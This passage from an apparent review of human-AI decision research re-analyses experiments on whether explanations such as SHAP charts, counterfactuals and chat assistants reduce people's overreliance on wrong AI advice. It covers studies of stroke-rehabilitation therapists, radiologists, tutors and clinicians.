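Each group used a different interface to reach these explanations. One used a dashboard with tabs. Another used a simple chat assistant with buttons and menus, and a third used a version of that assistant that steered people towards the three features they had named as most important to their first answer. The last group typed questions to an assistant based on GPT-4.

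The paper reports accuracy and agreement with the AI. In a two-way decision, these are enough to work out how often people accepted right advice (a) and wrong advice (b):

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

agreement = 0.7a + 0.3b

| Interface | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 76% | 70% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
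| Simple chat | 90% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Chat about own reasons | 85% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 chat | 87% | 93% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Rounding in the published figures could shift the rates for wrong advice by up to two points. RAIR (switching to right advice) and RSR (keeping a correct first answer) come directly from the paper.

People barely distinguished right advice from wrong even without explanations, and with explanations they accepted more of both. Overreliance in the strict sense (1 − RSR) rose from 43% with advice alone to 71% with the dashboard and 89% with the GPT-4 assistant. The fall in RSR was significant for every interface with explanations, but the differences in RAIR were not significant at the corrected threshold of 0.0125 (p = 0.026). Accuracy ranged only from 62 to 67%, with no significant differences, while accepting all the advice would have given 70%. Accuracy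 changed little because most of the advice was right, so accepting more of it made up for the additional mistakes.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each person saw only three wrong answers. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group in a follow-up, so its results are less directly comparable with those of the other groups.

The assistant steered people towards their own reasons by inviting them to try changing the features behind their first answer, or by telling them how those features figured in the AI's explanation. This was the closest the experiment came to helping people form a suspicion, but it did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the simple chat.

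He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. In an exploratory analysis, people who reported more understanding and trust tended to abandon more of their correct answers. The GPT-4 group was also the worst at identifying the features that SHAP ranked as most important to the model, even though they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people who saw only the advice. These findings are consistent with such an illusion, but the correlation does not show that it caused the overreliance.

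### Isolating the what-if tool

The effect of the what-if function in He and colleagues' study is unknown because every interface with explanations also included the other four types. Additional information can make people more likely to accept advice even when they cannot edit anything. In the used-car experiment of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people with the plainest display accepted 67.8% of right advice and rejected 43.8% of wrong advice, while those with the most detailed display accepted 77.4% and rejected 35.4%.

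Some recent research tools let people edit the explanation instead of the inputs for a case. In *Editable XAI* (2026), 14 participants wrote and revised a rule, trying to make it more accurate while keeping it one they could understand and agree with. A tool like this could suit a therapist who objects that a raised shoulder should not improve a patient's score, because changing the shoulder reading would leave that rule in the model. But revising a rule is a different task from deciding whether to accept advice about a particular patient.

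Few experiments isolate the what-if tool, so its own effect on overreliance is largely unknown. A direct test would give two groups the same advice and highlights but let only one group edit the inputs. Some of the wrong advice would have to come from a misread input that participants could check against a recording, because the tool has the clearest chance of helping with such errors.

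## The stroke rehabilitation experiment with therapists and laypeople

Lee and Chew compared salient features with counterfactuals on the task that the invented movement example is based on, using videos of real stroke patients. Few other experiments test specialists, use a real model's mistakes and report results separately for right and wrong advice. The abstract reports that counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong advice by 21% compared with salient features, but that figure measures something other than overreliance on wrong advice, and the paper's other results suggest effects of very different sizes.

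### Participants, videos and displays

Seven therapists and ten laypeople took part online. The therapists had 5 to 25 years of experience in stroke rehabilitation, with an average of almost 13. The laypeople were university students with no such experience. Everyone started with a tutorial on scoring.

The videos came from a collection of 300 recordings of 15 stroke patients, who each did the exercise ten times with each arm. Range of motion and compensation each had a scale from 0 to 2. For compensation, a score of 2 means none, 1 means noticeable compensation in one joint, and 0 means noticeable compensation in more than two joints. The guidelines give no score for compensation in exactly two joints, and those for range of motion also have a gap.

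The AI was a neural network. To test it, Lee and Chew trained it on 14 patients, had it score the fifteenth, and repeated this for every patient. They measured its success with the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For a score of 2, for example, precision is the share of the model's 2s that were correct, and recall is the share of the movements that should have received a 2 that the model scored 2. The network's average F1 was 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation. Lee and Chew also used F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, to measure how well people scored the videos.

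One display showed the AI's score with a salient-feature explanation, a radar chart of the three features with the largest SHAP contributions. The chart had one axis per feature and let participants compare the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other display added counterfactuals, written as text, to the same chart. Lee and Chew expected the text to make people review the advice more analytically.

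The DiCE software searched for three altered cases close to the patient's own. It could change only the features that SHAP had selected, and only within ranges taken from data on normal movement. In the paper's example, the AI's score for range of motion would drop from 2 to 0 if the patient's maximum shoulder abduction (how far the arm lifts sideways) fell to 0.65 and the range of elbow flexion fell to 0.19.

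All 17 people used both displays, in random order, with eight cases for each. They first scored each case from the video alone, then saw the AI's score and explanation and gave a final score. Lee and Chew chose the cases so that the AI was right on three of the eight and wrong on five.

| Final decisions with each display | Right advice | Wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 21 | 35 | 56 |
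| Laypeople | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| All | 51 | 85 | 136 |

The experiment used mistakes the network had really made, which is an advantage over experiments with invented errors. But these mistakes were much more common in the experiment than in the network's test results.

### Accuracy before and after seeing the advice

Wrong advice made both groups less accurate than they had been on their own, whichever display they used.

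| Fall in F1 on wrong advice | Salient features | Salient features and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Laypeople | 18.0 | 14.0 |

Right advice improved people's scoring, but by the paper's thresholds the improvement was significant only for therapists with counterfactuals (p < 0.1) and laypeople with salient features alone (p < 0.05). Over all eight cases, people mostly did worse with the AI than without it, as one would expect when most of its advice is wrong.

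Accuracy fell less with counterfactuals than with the other display when the AI's advice was wrong. But the significance tests for accuracy only compare people's final scores with their own first scores, so they don't show whether the difference between the two displays was significant.

The falls also seem to represent very few answers. With wrong advice, the therapists appear to have lost a net three correct answers out of 35 (8.6%) with salient features and one (2.9%) with counterfactuals. The laypeople appear to have lost a net nine out of 50 (18%) with salient features and seven (14%) with counterfactuals. The displays would then differ by two answers in each group. These counts are inferred from the reported falls in F1. The match is probably no coincidence, because when every case gets exactly one score, a common way of averaging F1 over the possible scores gives the percentage of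 correct answers. The reported fall of 2.8 rather than 2.9 could come from subtracting two rounded percentages, such as 68.6 from 71.4.

### What the 21% refers to

The 21% comes from counting decisions. Lee and Chew call a decision "right" if the person accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. Participants made 29 more right decisions, and so 29 fewer wrong ones, with counterfactuals than with salient features alone. Dividing 29 by all 136 decisions gives 21%.

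This figure combines responses to wrong and right advice, so it is not a 21% fall in acceptance of wrong advice. It also pools two groups with very different results. The therapists made 5 more right decisions out of 56 (9%, p < 0.1), and the laypeople made 24 more out of 80 (30%, p < 0.01).

Later descriptions repeat the abstract's wording. Lee's summary of the Lee and Chew paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists a 21% reduction in overreliance on wrong outputs. Lee's *Research Statement* (2025) gives 21% as the figure for therapists, but it is the figure for therapists and laypeople combined.

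### A recount by type of advice

Lee and Chew also give the changes for right and wrong advice separately, but they divide each change by the group's total number of decisions. For example, therapists rejected 11 more wrong answers, which they report as 19% of 56. Only 35 of those 56 answers were wrong, so the rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 31 percentage points. The table shows all the changes recalculated this way.

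| Change when counterfactuals were added | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | +11 of 35 (+31 points) | −6 of 21 (−29 points) | +5 of 56 |
| Laypeople | +28 of 50 (+56 points) | −4 of 30 (−13 points) | +24 of 80 |
| All | +39 of 85 (+46 points) | −10 of 51 (−20 points) | +29 of 136 |

The changes Lee and Chew report with their chart of the four outcomes match the totals in their other chart, since 11 − 6 = 5 and 28 − 4 = 24.

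By this count, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 46 percentage points. The relative fall was at least 46%, because people could have accepted at most all 85 wrong answers at the start. The 21% in the abstract therefore understates the change in this count, and it also excludes the right advice that people rejected.

Therapists rejected about 30 percentage points more of both wrong and right advice with counterfactuals than with salient features, which looks much like general distrust. As an invented example, suppose they rejected 14 of the 35 wrong answers and 3 of the 21 right ones with salient features. The reported changes would raise these counts to 25 and 9 with counterfactuals, and the therapists' ability to tell wrong advice from right (d′) would fall from 0.81 to 0.75. A lower threshold for rejecting advice would then be enough to explain the result, though other starting counts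 would give a different d′.

General distrust explains the laypeople's changes less well. If they had rejected 4 more of the 30 right answers only because their threshold for rejecting advice was lower, their rejection of wrong answers could have risen by about 41 points at most, but the table shows a rise of 56. (This estimate treats the group as one person and uses the usual correction for rates of zero.) The laypeople's final decisions therefore suggest that counterfactuals helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, if the counterfactuals caused the change.

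### If the AI were right more often

The net-effect formula shows what the same changes would mean for an AI that was right more often. For all participants, the net effect is

share of wrong advice × 46 − share of right advice × 20

in percentage points. The result is zero when the AI is right about 70% of the time.

| Net change in right decisions if the AI is right | Therapists | Laypeople | All |
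|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% of the time, as in the experiment | +8.9 points | +30.0 points | +21.3 points |
| 70% of the time | −10.6 points | +7.5 points | 0.0 points |
| 90% of the time | −22.6 points | −6.4 points | −13.1 points |
| Break-even point | 52% | 81% | 70% |

A working system would often be right more than 52% of the time, and this network's F1 scores suggest that it would be too. In that case, based on these figures, adding counterfactuals would lead therapists to make more mistakes overall.

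This calculation uses a small sample and is not a finding of the experiment. If therapists had rejected three additional right answers instead of six, their break-even point would be 69%. People would probably also respond differently to an AI that was usually right, so the rates might not apply at all.

The calculation also overcounts correct decisions because it assumes that everyone who rejects wrong advice chooses the right score. With three possible scores, they could choose another wrong one. If a quarter of the additional rejections led to another wrong score, the overall break-even point would drop from 70% to 64%.

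### Many more rejections, few more correct answers

The counts are hard to reconcile with the F1 scores. People rejected 39 more wrong AI answers with counterfactuals than with salient features alone. But if the falls in F1 are percentages of correct answers, the net loss of correct answers was only four smaller with counterfactuals (two in each group), which leaves 35 of the extra rejections unexplained.

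Some people may have rejected the AI's score and then chosen another wrong one. This would also fit Lee and Chew's finding that people's scores agreed less when counterfactuals came with wrong advice.

A later study of the same task shows that therapists can reject wrong AI advice and still give a wrong score. Lee and colleagues tested 16 therapists in 2024 with four right and four wrong AI answers per display. With a salient-feature display, the therapists rejected about 89% of the wrong answers, but their F1 on those cases was only 68. If F1 is again the percentage correct, nearly a quarter of these rejections ended in a wrong score. When the advice was right, accepting it meant giving the correct score, and the two figures almost match (89% accepted, F1 of 88).

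This explanation seems unlikely to account for the whole gap in the 2023 experiment. If the laypeople had started equally accurate with both displays, 26 of their 28 additional rejections would have had to end in another wrong score.

Alternatively, people's first answers may already have differed between the displays. The counts compare only final decisions, so someone who disagreed with the AI from the start and kept their answer counts as having rejected wrong advice. The explanation cannot have caused a difference in first answers to the same case, because people had not yet seen it.

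Lee and Chew balanced the assignment of cases to displays, which should have kept such differences small, but with 17 people, chance could still have produced some. The results for right advice show some sign of this. Therapists gave six fewer correct final answers with counterfactuals than with salient features, yet their improvement over their first answers reached p < 0.1 only with counterfactuals. The simplest explanation is that their first answers were worse in the counterfactual condition.

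Relative self-reliance (RSR) would help separate these explanations because it counts only cases where someone had a correct answer before receiving wrong advice from the AI. Lee and Chew planned to count how often people changed their decisions, but their results do not include that count. Until someone reports it, the four-answer difference is the safer guide to how the counterfactuals affected people who had already formed a judgement.

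### Time, trust and usability

Counterfactuals made each decision slower.

| Average time per decision | Salient features | Salient features and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 49 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Laypeople | 63 seconds | 80 seconds |
| All | 57 seconds | 75 seconds |

The additional 18 seconds include the time needed to read the text.

People also trusted the AI less with counterfactuals than with salient features. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average trust score was about 74 with salient features and 45 with counterfactuals (p < 0.01), although the AI was right on three of eight cases in both conditions. One therapist thought the AI with salient features was more accurate.

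This contrasts with earlier research. Röber and colleagues cite two studies in which counterfactuals increased trust and two that could not confirm this effect. The difference may be partly because Lee and Chew's participants saw an AI that was usually wrong, but it was usually wrong with both displays.

Lee and Chew regard the lower score as better calibrated because 45 is closer than 74 to the AI's accuracy of 37.5%. But the questionnaire was about whether participants could trust the AI's scores or analysis, not how often they thought it was right. When an AI is usually wrong, anything that lowers trust will also seem to improve calibration. If the AI had been right more than about 60% of the time, 74 would have been closer.

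Participants rated the salient-feature display as more useful, less effortful and less frustrating, and they were more willing to use it in practice (all p < 0.01). Ratings of insight and transparency did not differ significantly. One therapist said the chart was "faster to read and process information", while another said that counterfactuals "provide a second view to help assessment".

Participants were evenly divided over which display they preferred. The paper's table shows totals of eight for salient features, eight for counterfactuals and one neutral. The text gives seven on each side, and the table lists eight therapists and nine laypeople instead of seven and ten, so the split within each group is uncertain.

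### What the displays leave untested

The experiment had no condition that showed the AI's score without an explanation, so the drops in accuracy on wrong advice combine the effects of the advice and its explanation. The radar chart may have made wrong advice more convincing, and the counterfactuals may only have undone some of that harm. If so, showing the score alone might have worked as well as adding counterfactuals.

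*AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions, with a financial incentive to get them right. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. By the net-effect formula, these explanations would help overall if the AI was right more than about 52% of the time, whereas Lee and Chew's counterfactuals would help only if the AI's accuracy was below a certain level.

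Participants also never saw counterfactuals without the chart. Lee and Chew included the chart in both displays because earlier research had found that therapists preferred feature-based explanations and used them to confirm their assessments. The experiment therefore measured what counterfactuals add to salient features, so it cannot show which works better alone. The counterfactuals could change only the three features that SHAP had selected, so if the AI's mistake came from another feature, neither explanation would have shown it.

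The explanations also differed in format. People saw the salient features as a picture and the counterfactuals as sentences full of numbers. A therapist can compare the two sides of a patient's body on a chart, but may struggle to judge from a video whether an elbow value is above or below 0.19. Some of the added time, frustration and distrust may come from the text format. Lee and Chew note that one therapist found the text potentially confusing, and they cite research in which clinicians understood counterfactuals better when the explanations included graphics.

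The experiment had so few participants that its statistics support only cautious conclusions. The therapists' net gain of five right decisions was significant only at the 90% level, the weakest of the three levels Lee and Chew use (90%, 95% and 99%). If there were no real effect, about one test in ten would reach that level by chance. The paper includes many tests and reports no correction for their number. Each therapist made eight of the 56 decisions, so one unusually sceptical person could account for much of the therapists' result.

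### The scores that counted as wrong

The reference scores came from a single therapist, so other therapists might have given some of the scores that counted as wrong advice. *Designing Personalized Interaction of a Socially Assistive Robot for Stroke Rehabilitation Therapy* (2020) used recordings of 15 stroke patients doing this and two other exercises, with scores from two therapists. Its model matched a therapist's scores with an average F1 of 0.80 to 0.83, which the paper describes as comparable to the agreement between the two therapists, so specialists evidently disagree about some of these movements.

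Lee and Chew probably made this problem worse by how they chose cases. They needed five wrong answers per display, so they picked videos on which the network disagreed with the reference therapist. Such videos are likely to include many ambiguous movements. A participant who agreed with the AI on an ambiguous movement would count as overreliant, even if half of all therapists would have done the same. This affects both displays, so it does not obviously favour counterfactuals, but it makes the amount of real overreliance uncertain.

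Newer data could reduce the problem. *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) recorded 105 stroke survivors doing the Action Research Arm Test, a standard test of arm function. Several raters scored 788 exercises from 88 of the survivors at every level of the assessment. With data like this, an experimenter could restrict wrong advice to scores that no rater gave.

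### The authors' replies, and later experiments

Lee and Chew accept that their small sample limits how far their results apply, but say that such samples are not unusual in similar research. Therapists are difficult to recruit, but a small sample still makes the estimates less precise. Lee and Chew call for tests with other tasks, models and ways of presenting explanations. They also note that they did not examine fidelity, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model. They defend the design by stressing that the scores and explanations came from a trained model rather than a simulation.

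There appears to be no direct replication. Lee's *Research Statement* lists later experiments by his group, but they tested other displays. The 2024 study compared salient features alone with salient features plus an introduction to the AI that used similar past patients. It had no counterfactual condition.

The 2024 study did repeat one part of the earlier result. With the salient-feature display, the therapists' F1 on wrong advice fell from 79 to 68, a drop of 11 points compared with 8.6 in 2023. But they ended up agreeing with only about 11% of the wrong answers, so counterfactuals could not have reduced their agreement as much as in 2023. In that experiment, counterfactuals reduced the number of wrong answers therapists agreed with by 11 out of 35, so the therapists must have agreed with at least 31% when they saw salient features.

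Experiments with related explanations on other tasks have had mixed results. Cau and Spano's exploratory loan results also suggest less overreliance with counterfactuals, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant change in overreliance with contrastive explanations.

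## How specialists and non-experts differ in catching wrong advice

In Lee and Chew's experiment, wrong AI advice reduced therapists' accuracy less than laypeople's. But specialists can lose less accuracy without being any better at recognising wrong advice, for instance by following less advice of every kind. In other experiments, some specialists were better than people with less training at telling right advice from wrong, while others only rejected more advice overall.

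### Skill, knowledge of the AI and confidence

Expertise covers several things that differ in how they affect people's ability to catch wrong advice. One is skill at the task, or how accurate a person is without AI. A skilled therapist can compare the advice with her own answer. She may also notice something the model does not measure, such as a patient leaning the trunk towards the cup when the model uses only the arm joints. Someone who cannot score the movement may have only the explanation to go on.

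Skill also determines what a disagreement with the AI means. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that a person alone is right with probability s and the AI with probability a, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is the one in the wrong is

s × (1 − a) ÷ [s × (1 − a) + a × (1 − s)]

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and disagrees with a person on a question with two possible answers. The chance that the person is right is 69% for a therapist who is right 90% of the time and 27% for a layperson who is right 60% of the time. The therapist should therefore usually keep her answer, and the layperson should usually switch. This means a layperson who follows the AI is not necessarily being careless. These figures are approximate because some cases are hard for both the person and the AI.

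A person can also know how the AI fails, for example that the camera misreads the elbow whenever the arm points towards the lens. Someone without clinical training can learn this, and a clinician with 20 years' experience may not know it. Chen and colleagues, in their think-aloud study of income and biography predictions, treated people's intuitions about an AI's limitations as separate from their intuitions about the task. Knowing the specific pattern of errors can help people tell right advice from wrong, while knowing only that the AI sometimes fails is more likely to make them distrust it in general.

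Greater confidence in their own answers makes people reject more advice, right or wrong, but it does not make their first answers better. It helps them tell right advice from wrong only if they are more confident when they are right, because they then give up mainly the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Training may raise confidence and skill by different amounts, and specialists whose confidence exceeds their skill would reject too much good advice.

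### Radiologists and physicians with less training

The clearest evidence that skill helps comes from *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each person diagnosed eight patients and saw diagnostic advice from the start, without explanations. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all of it, but the researchers randomly labelled it as coming from an AI or from an experienced radiologist.

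Each person saw two cases with wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28.3% overcame the wrong advice in both cases and 27.5% in neither, compared with 17.3% and 41.7% of the other physicians. We can use these shares to calculate each group's accuracy when the advice was wrong. Adding the reported gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice gives the group's accuracy when the advice was right.

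| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Correct diagnoses with wrong advice | 50% | 38% |
| Gap | 40 points | 38 points |
| d′ | 1.32 | 0.37 |

The radiologists accepted more right advice and overcame more wrong advice, so they weren't just more likely to reject advice in general. However, the d′ calculation counts every wrong diagnosis after wrong advice as acceptance of that advice. The less trained physicians probably rejected wrong advice but then made a different mistake more often than the radiologists did. If so, their d′ of 0.37 is too low, and some of the radiologists' advantage would come from their skill at finding the right diagnosis rather than at spotting wrong advice.

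The physicians' ratings suggest that radiologists were also better at noticing bad advice. Radiologists rated the quality of wrong advice 1.00 points lower than that of right advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.40 points lower. Yet the radiologists made a wrong diagnosis in half of the cases with wrong advice. Some of these cases involved abnormalities in places where readers are known to miss them often, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

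Radiologists also rated the quality of advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label had no significant effect on their diagnoses, so their stated distrust of AI did not protect them against its mistakes.

### When a fall in accuracy depends on the starting level

*Do as AI say* does not show that wrong advice harmed radiologists less. A post about the research, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, describes overreliance as more pronounced in the less trained physicians. They did make more wrong diagnoses after wrong advice (62% compared with 50%), but they also made more when the advice was right. The size of the drop between right and wrong advice can make either group look more vulnerable:

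| Drop from right to wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 | 38 |
| Share of correct diagnoses lost | 44% | 50% |
| Odds of a correct diagnosis divided by | 9.3 | 5.0 |

The experiment had no condition without advice, so the drop combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Only a comparison with unaided accuracy on the same cases could separate the two effects.

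Low accuracy without AI can also hide overreliance, because it leaves fewer correct answers to lose. Suppose that, on cases where the AI is wrong, a therapist working alone is right 80% of the time and a layperson 40%. If the therapist gives up a tenth of her correct answers and the layperson a fifth, both lose 8 percentage points, although the layperson overrelies twice as much in the strict sense. A lower starting level therefore cannot by itself explain why the laypeople in Lee and Chew's study lost more accuracy than the therapists. If the laypeople did start lower, their larger loss understates how much more readily they gave up correct answers.

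### Adding explanations to the X-rays

Two later experiments reused these X-ray cases to test explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 222 physicians received only correct advice. Some also saw an annotation on the X-ray marking where the condition was visible. Annotations raised the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7% (p = 0.04). Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4%, which was not significant (p = 0.12). With annotations, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

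The pattern makes sense if radiologists already knew where to look. But a significant result in only one group does not establish that annotations helped the groups by different amounts, and the statistical model did not test for this. The experiment also provides no evidence on whether annotations protect against errors, since an annotation that helps a non-specialist find a real abnormality might also help persuade them of a false one.

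Physicians who reported knowing more about AI in general were more accurate (odds ratio 1.34) and more confident. This is not evidence that knowing about an AI's failures helps, because there were no failures to detect. Radiologists also reported knowing more about AI than the other physicians did.

In 2022, a team based mainly at Johns Hopkins University tested explanations with both right and wrong advice. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency physicians in the United States, most of them still in training. They opened each X-ray before seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was again right for six cases and wrong for two. Half of the explanation conditions used salient-feature explanations, in which boxes hand-drawn by radiologists marked the image regions that supposedly informed the advice. The others showed a typical X-ray of the proposed diagnosis for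 comparison.

| Correct diagnoses, both groups together | Boxes on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was right, but the small difference when it was wrong could be due to chance. Physicians also followed the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether or not it was right. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification.

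Both groups contributed to the low accuracy on wrong advice. Across the two displays, physicians made 107 correct diagnoses in 429 cases with wrong advice. Radiologists were 60% of the participants, so they would have judged about 257 of those cases. Even if radiologists had made all 107 correct diagnoses, they would have been right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% in *Do as AI say*, and their real accuracy was presumably lower.

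The explanations may not be why physicians accepted wrong advice. No group saw the advice without an explanation. The interface also filled in the AI's diagnosis in advance and let physicians accept, edit or discard it, which may have encouraged acceptance. Still, radiologists with explanations were wrong in most of these cases.

On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.39 points more useful. As in the 2021 experiment, specialists were better at judging the quality of advice than at resisting wrong advice.

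Expertise also changed how physicians used the AI's stated confidence, at least when the advice was right. Internal and emergency physicians did better with the boxes than with the typical example only when the AI was highly confident, and radiologists only when it was less confident. The researchers suggest that confident advice with a precise box especially swayed the less trained physicians, while radiologists were especially sceptical of uncertain advice that came with an example.

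### Tutors who rejected more advice

A professional background does not guarantee skill at a particular assessment task. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants who were not tutors. After a short training module, both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for instance because it recognised effort rather than ability. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist set the reference judgements.

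Everyone judged 20 responses without AI and 20 with each of four displays. One display showed only GPT-4's answer. The other three added a written reason, highlights on the parts of the praise that GPT-4 labeled effective, or both. The AI was right on 16 of the 20 responses in each set. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the other participants (69.6% versus 71.4%).

The table shows how often each group rejected wrong and right advice, with d′ calculated from the group averages. The first row shows how often people's answers would have differed from the AI's if they had not seen its advice.

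| Display | Tutors: wrong / right rejected | Tutors: d′ | Others: wrong / right rejected | Others: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 48.4% / 25.1% | 0.63 | 46.4% / 22.3% | 0.67 |
| Answer only | 34.0% / 20.6% | 0.41 | 24.5% / 13.4% | 0.42 |
| Written reason | 25.0% / 15.6% | 0.34 | 20.3% / 11.5% | 0.37 |
| Highlights | 34.6% / 20.2% | 0.44 | 20.8% / 9.9% | 0.47 |
| Both | 28.2% / 16.0% | 0.42 | 16.1% / 8.3% | 0.39 |

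Tutors overrelied significantly less than the other participants with three of the four displays, but they also rejected more right advice. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong was almost the same as that of the other participants with every display, so they differed only in having a lower threshold for rejecting advice.

Tutors lost less accuracy than the other participants when the AI was wrong because its advice influenced them less, whether it was right or wrong. On the responses that the AI got wrong, seeing its answer lowered tutors' accuracy by 14.4 points and the others' by 21.9. The two groups did about equally well on these responses without AI, so their starting levels cannot explain the difference. On the responses that the AI got right, seeing its answer raised tutors' accuracy by only 4.5 points and the others' by 8.9.

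The tutors' resistance to the AI's advice did not improve their accuracy. The unaided answers suggest that when people in either group would have disagreed with the AI, it was wrong only about a third of the time. Both groups would have done better by accepting all the advice. Based on the rates for the answer-only display, the tutors' extra rejections would make them more accurate than the others only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time.

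Adding written reasons made both groups accept more advice, whether right or wrong. Highlighting did not significantly change acceptance in either group. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy, and they made people slower. The tutoring study attributes the tutors' behaviour to scepticism or confidence in their own expertise, but it did not measure either. It is also a limited test of professional experience, because the tutors were 22 years old on average and the other participants were 39.

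### Tasks that people know well or less well

Researchers can compare tasks on which people know more or less, instead of comparing different people. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) used two tasks with 32 cases each. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first topic.

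Participants gave their own prediction, saw the AI's and then made a final one. A control group had no explanation, and the other groups each had one of four types:

- feature importance, which shows how much each input matters to the model in general
- feature contribution, which shows how much each input affected this answer
- nearest neighbours, which are similar past cases
- counterfactuals.

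Wang and Yin tested whether explanations had three benefits: a better understanding of the model, awareness of its uncertainty, and trust that matched its correctness. On the forest task, many explanations provided none of these. On the reoffending task, feature contributions did best, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve the match between trust and correctness.

This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to use an explanation. Most people have an opinion about whether a defendant's prior convictions make sense as the main reason for the advice, but few have one about how a hillside's shade affects spruce.

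The participants were not specialists in either task, and feeling familiar with crime is different from being able to predict it. In Liu and colleagues' pretrial task, people who could edit a defendant's details agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The two tasks also differ in their inputs and models, so familiarity may not fully explain the different results.

Non-experts can also catch some wrong advice without explanations. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) reports that people had some ability to tell when an AI was right or wrong, and that adding explanations did not significantly change this.

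### Specialists and the four classes of explanation

Experiments that give specialists counterfactuals are rare. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, studied 41 medical practitioners who often used decision support systems. As Lu, in *Clinical decision support*, describes the task, they confirmed or rejected prescriptions with the help of a simulated AI whose recommendations were sometimes wrong. Each practitioner saw four classes of explanation:

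- local explanations, which give the reasons for one recommendation
- example-based explanations, which use similar cases
- counterfactual explanations
- global explanations, which describe how the system works in general.

Naiseh and colleagues compared several classes of explanation and included a condition with no explanation. They found that how much practitioners thought an explanation helped them trust the AI appropriately depended on its class and on whether its design suited the constraints of their job. For example, a pharmacist with a queue of prescriptions may have no time for an explanation that she would value in a training session.

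Lu classifies the measure of trust in Naiseh and colleagues' study as self-reported. This matters because radiologists' opinions of advice in the X-ray experiments differed from what they did with it. Naiseh and colleagues also included no non-experts, so their study cannot show whether professional knowledge made any class of explanation more useful.

Specialists may reject counterfactuals altogether. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues watched eight American judges use a tool that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Some judges first mistook the counterfactuals for real changes in the defendant's circumstances. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them because they saw their role as judging the actual defendant. Assessors who think this way will not use counterfactuals to check the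 AI, however much they know about the cases.

### Specialists in studies from 2026

Experienced users may also pay less attention to explanations over time. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in intensive care. They showed the clinicians alerts about patients at risk of getting worse, each with two explanations that partly disagreed. The clinicians valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations and expected to need them less as they got to know a tool. Conflicting explanations did not greatly concern them as long as the alert was accurate.

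Every alert in the interviews was accurate. On a ward, clinicians do not know in advance whether an alert is accurate, and an odd explanation may be one of the few signs that it is wrong. A specialist who has stopped reading explanations because the tool is usually right would miss that sign. The interviews did not test whether specialists miss wrong alerts in this way.

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) reports results for wrong AI advice about lung cancer patients. Ten lung cancer specialists and ten other physicians, including general oncologists and trainees, each reviewed ten real cases. They predicted whether immunotherapy would control the disease, then saw a model's prediction with SHAP explanations and answered again. Predictions were scored against what had happened to each patient.

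Physicians' overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65% with the model's help (p = 0.04). They followed 74.5% of its correct suggestions, but they also followed most of its wrong ones. Specialists followed 72.2% of the wrong suggestions, and the other physicians followed 63.6%. Neither group was significantly more accurate than the other, before or after seeing the model's prediction.

The difference between 72.2% for specialists and 63.6% for the other physicians is weak evidence that specialists were more vulnerable. Both groups saw the same 100 patients, but no single number of wrong suggestions up to 100 could produce both percentages. Prelaj and colleagues therefore probably counted only cases in which a physician had first disagreed with the model. The smallest counts that fit are 13 of 18 for the specialists and 7 of 11 for the others, and with counts that small, the difference could easily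 be due to chance. The study also had no group that saw the prediction without SHAP, so the explanations may not have influenced these decisions.

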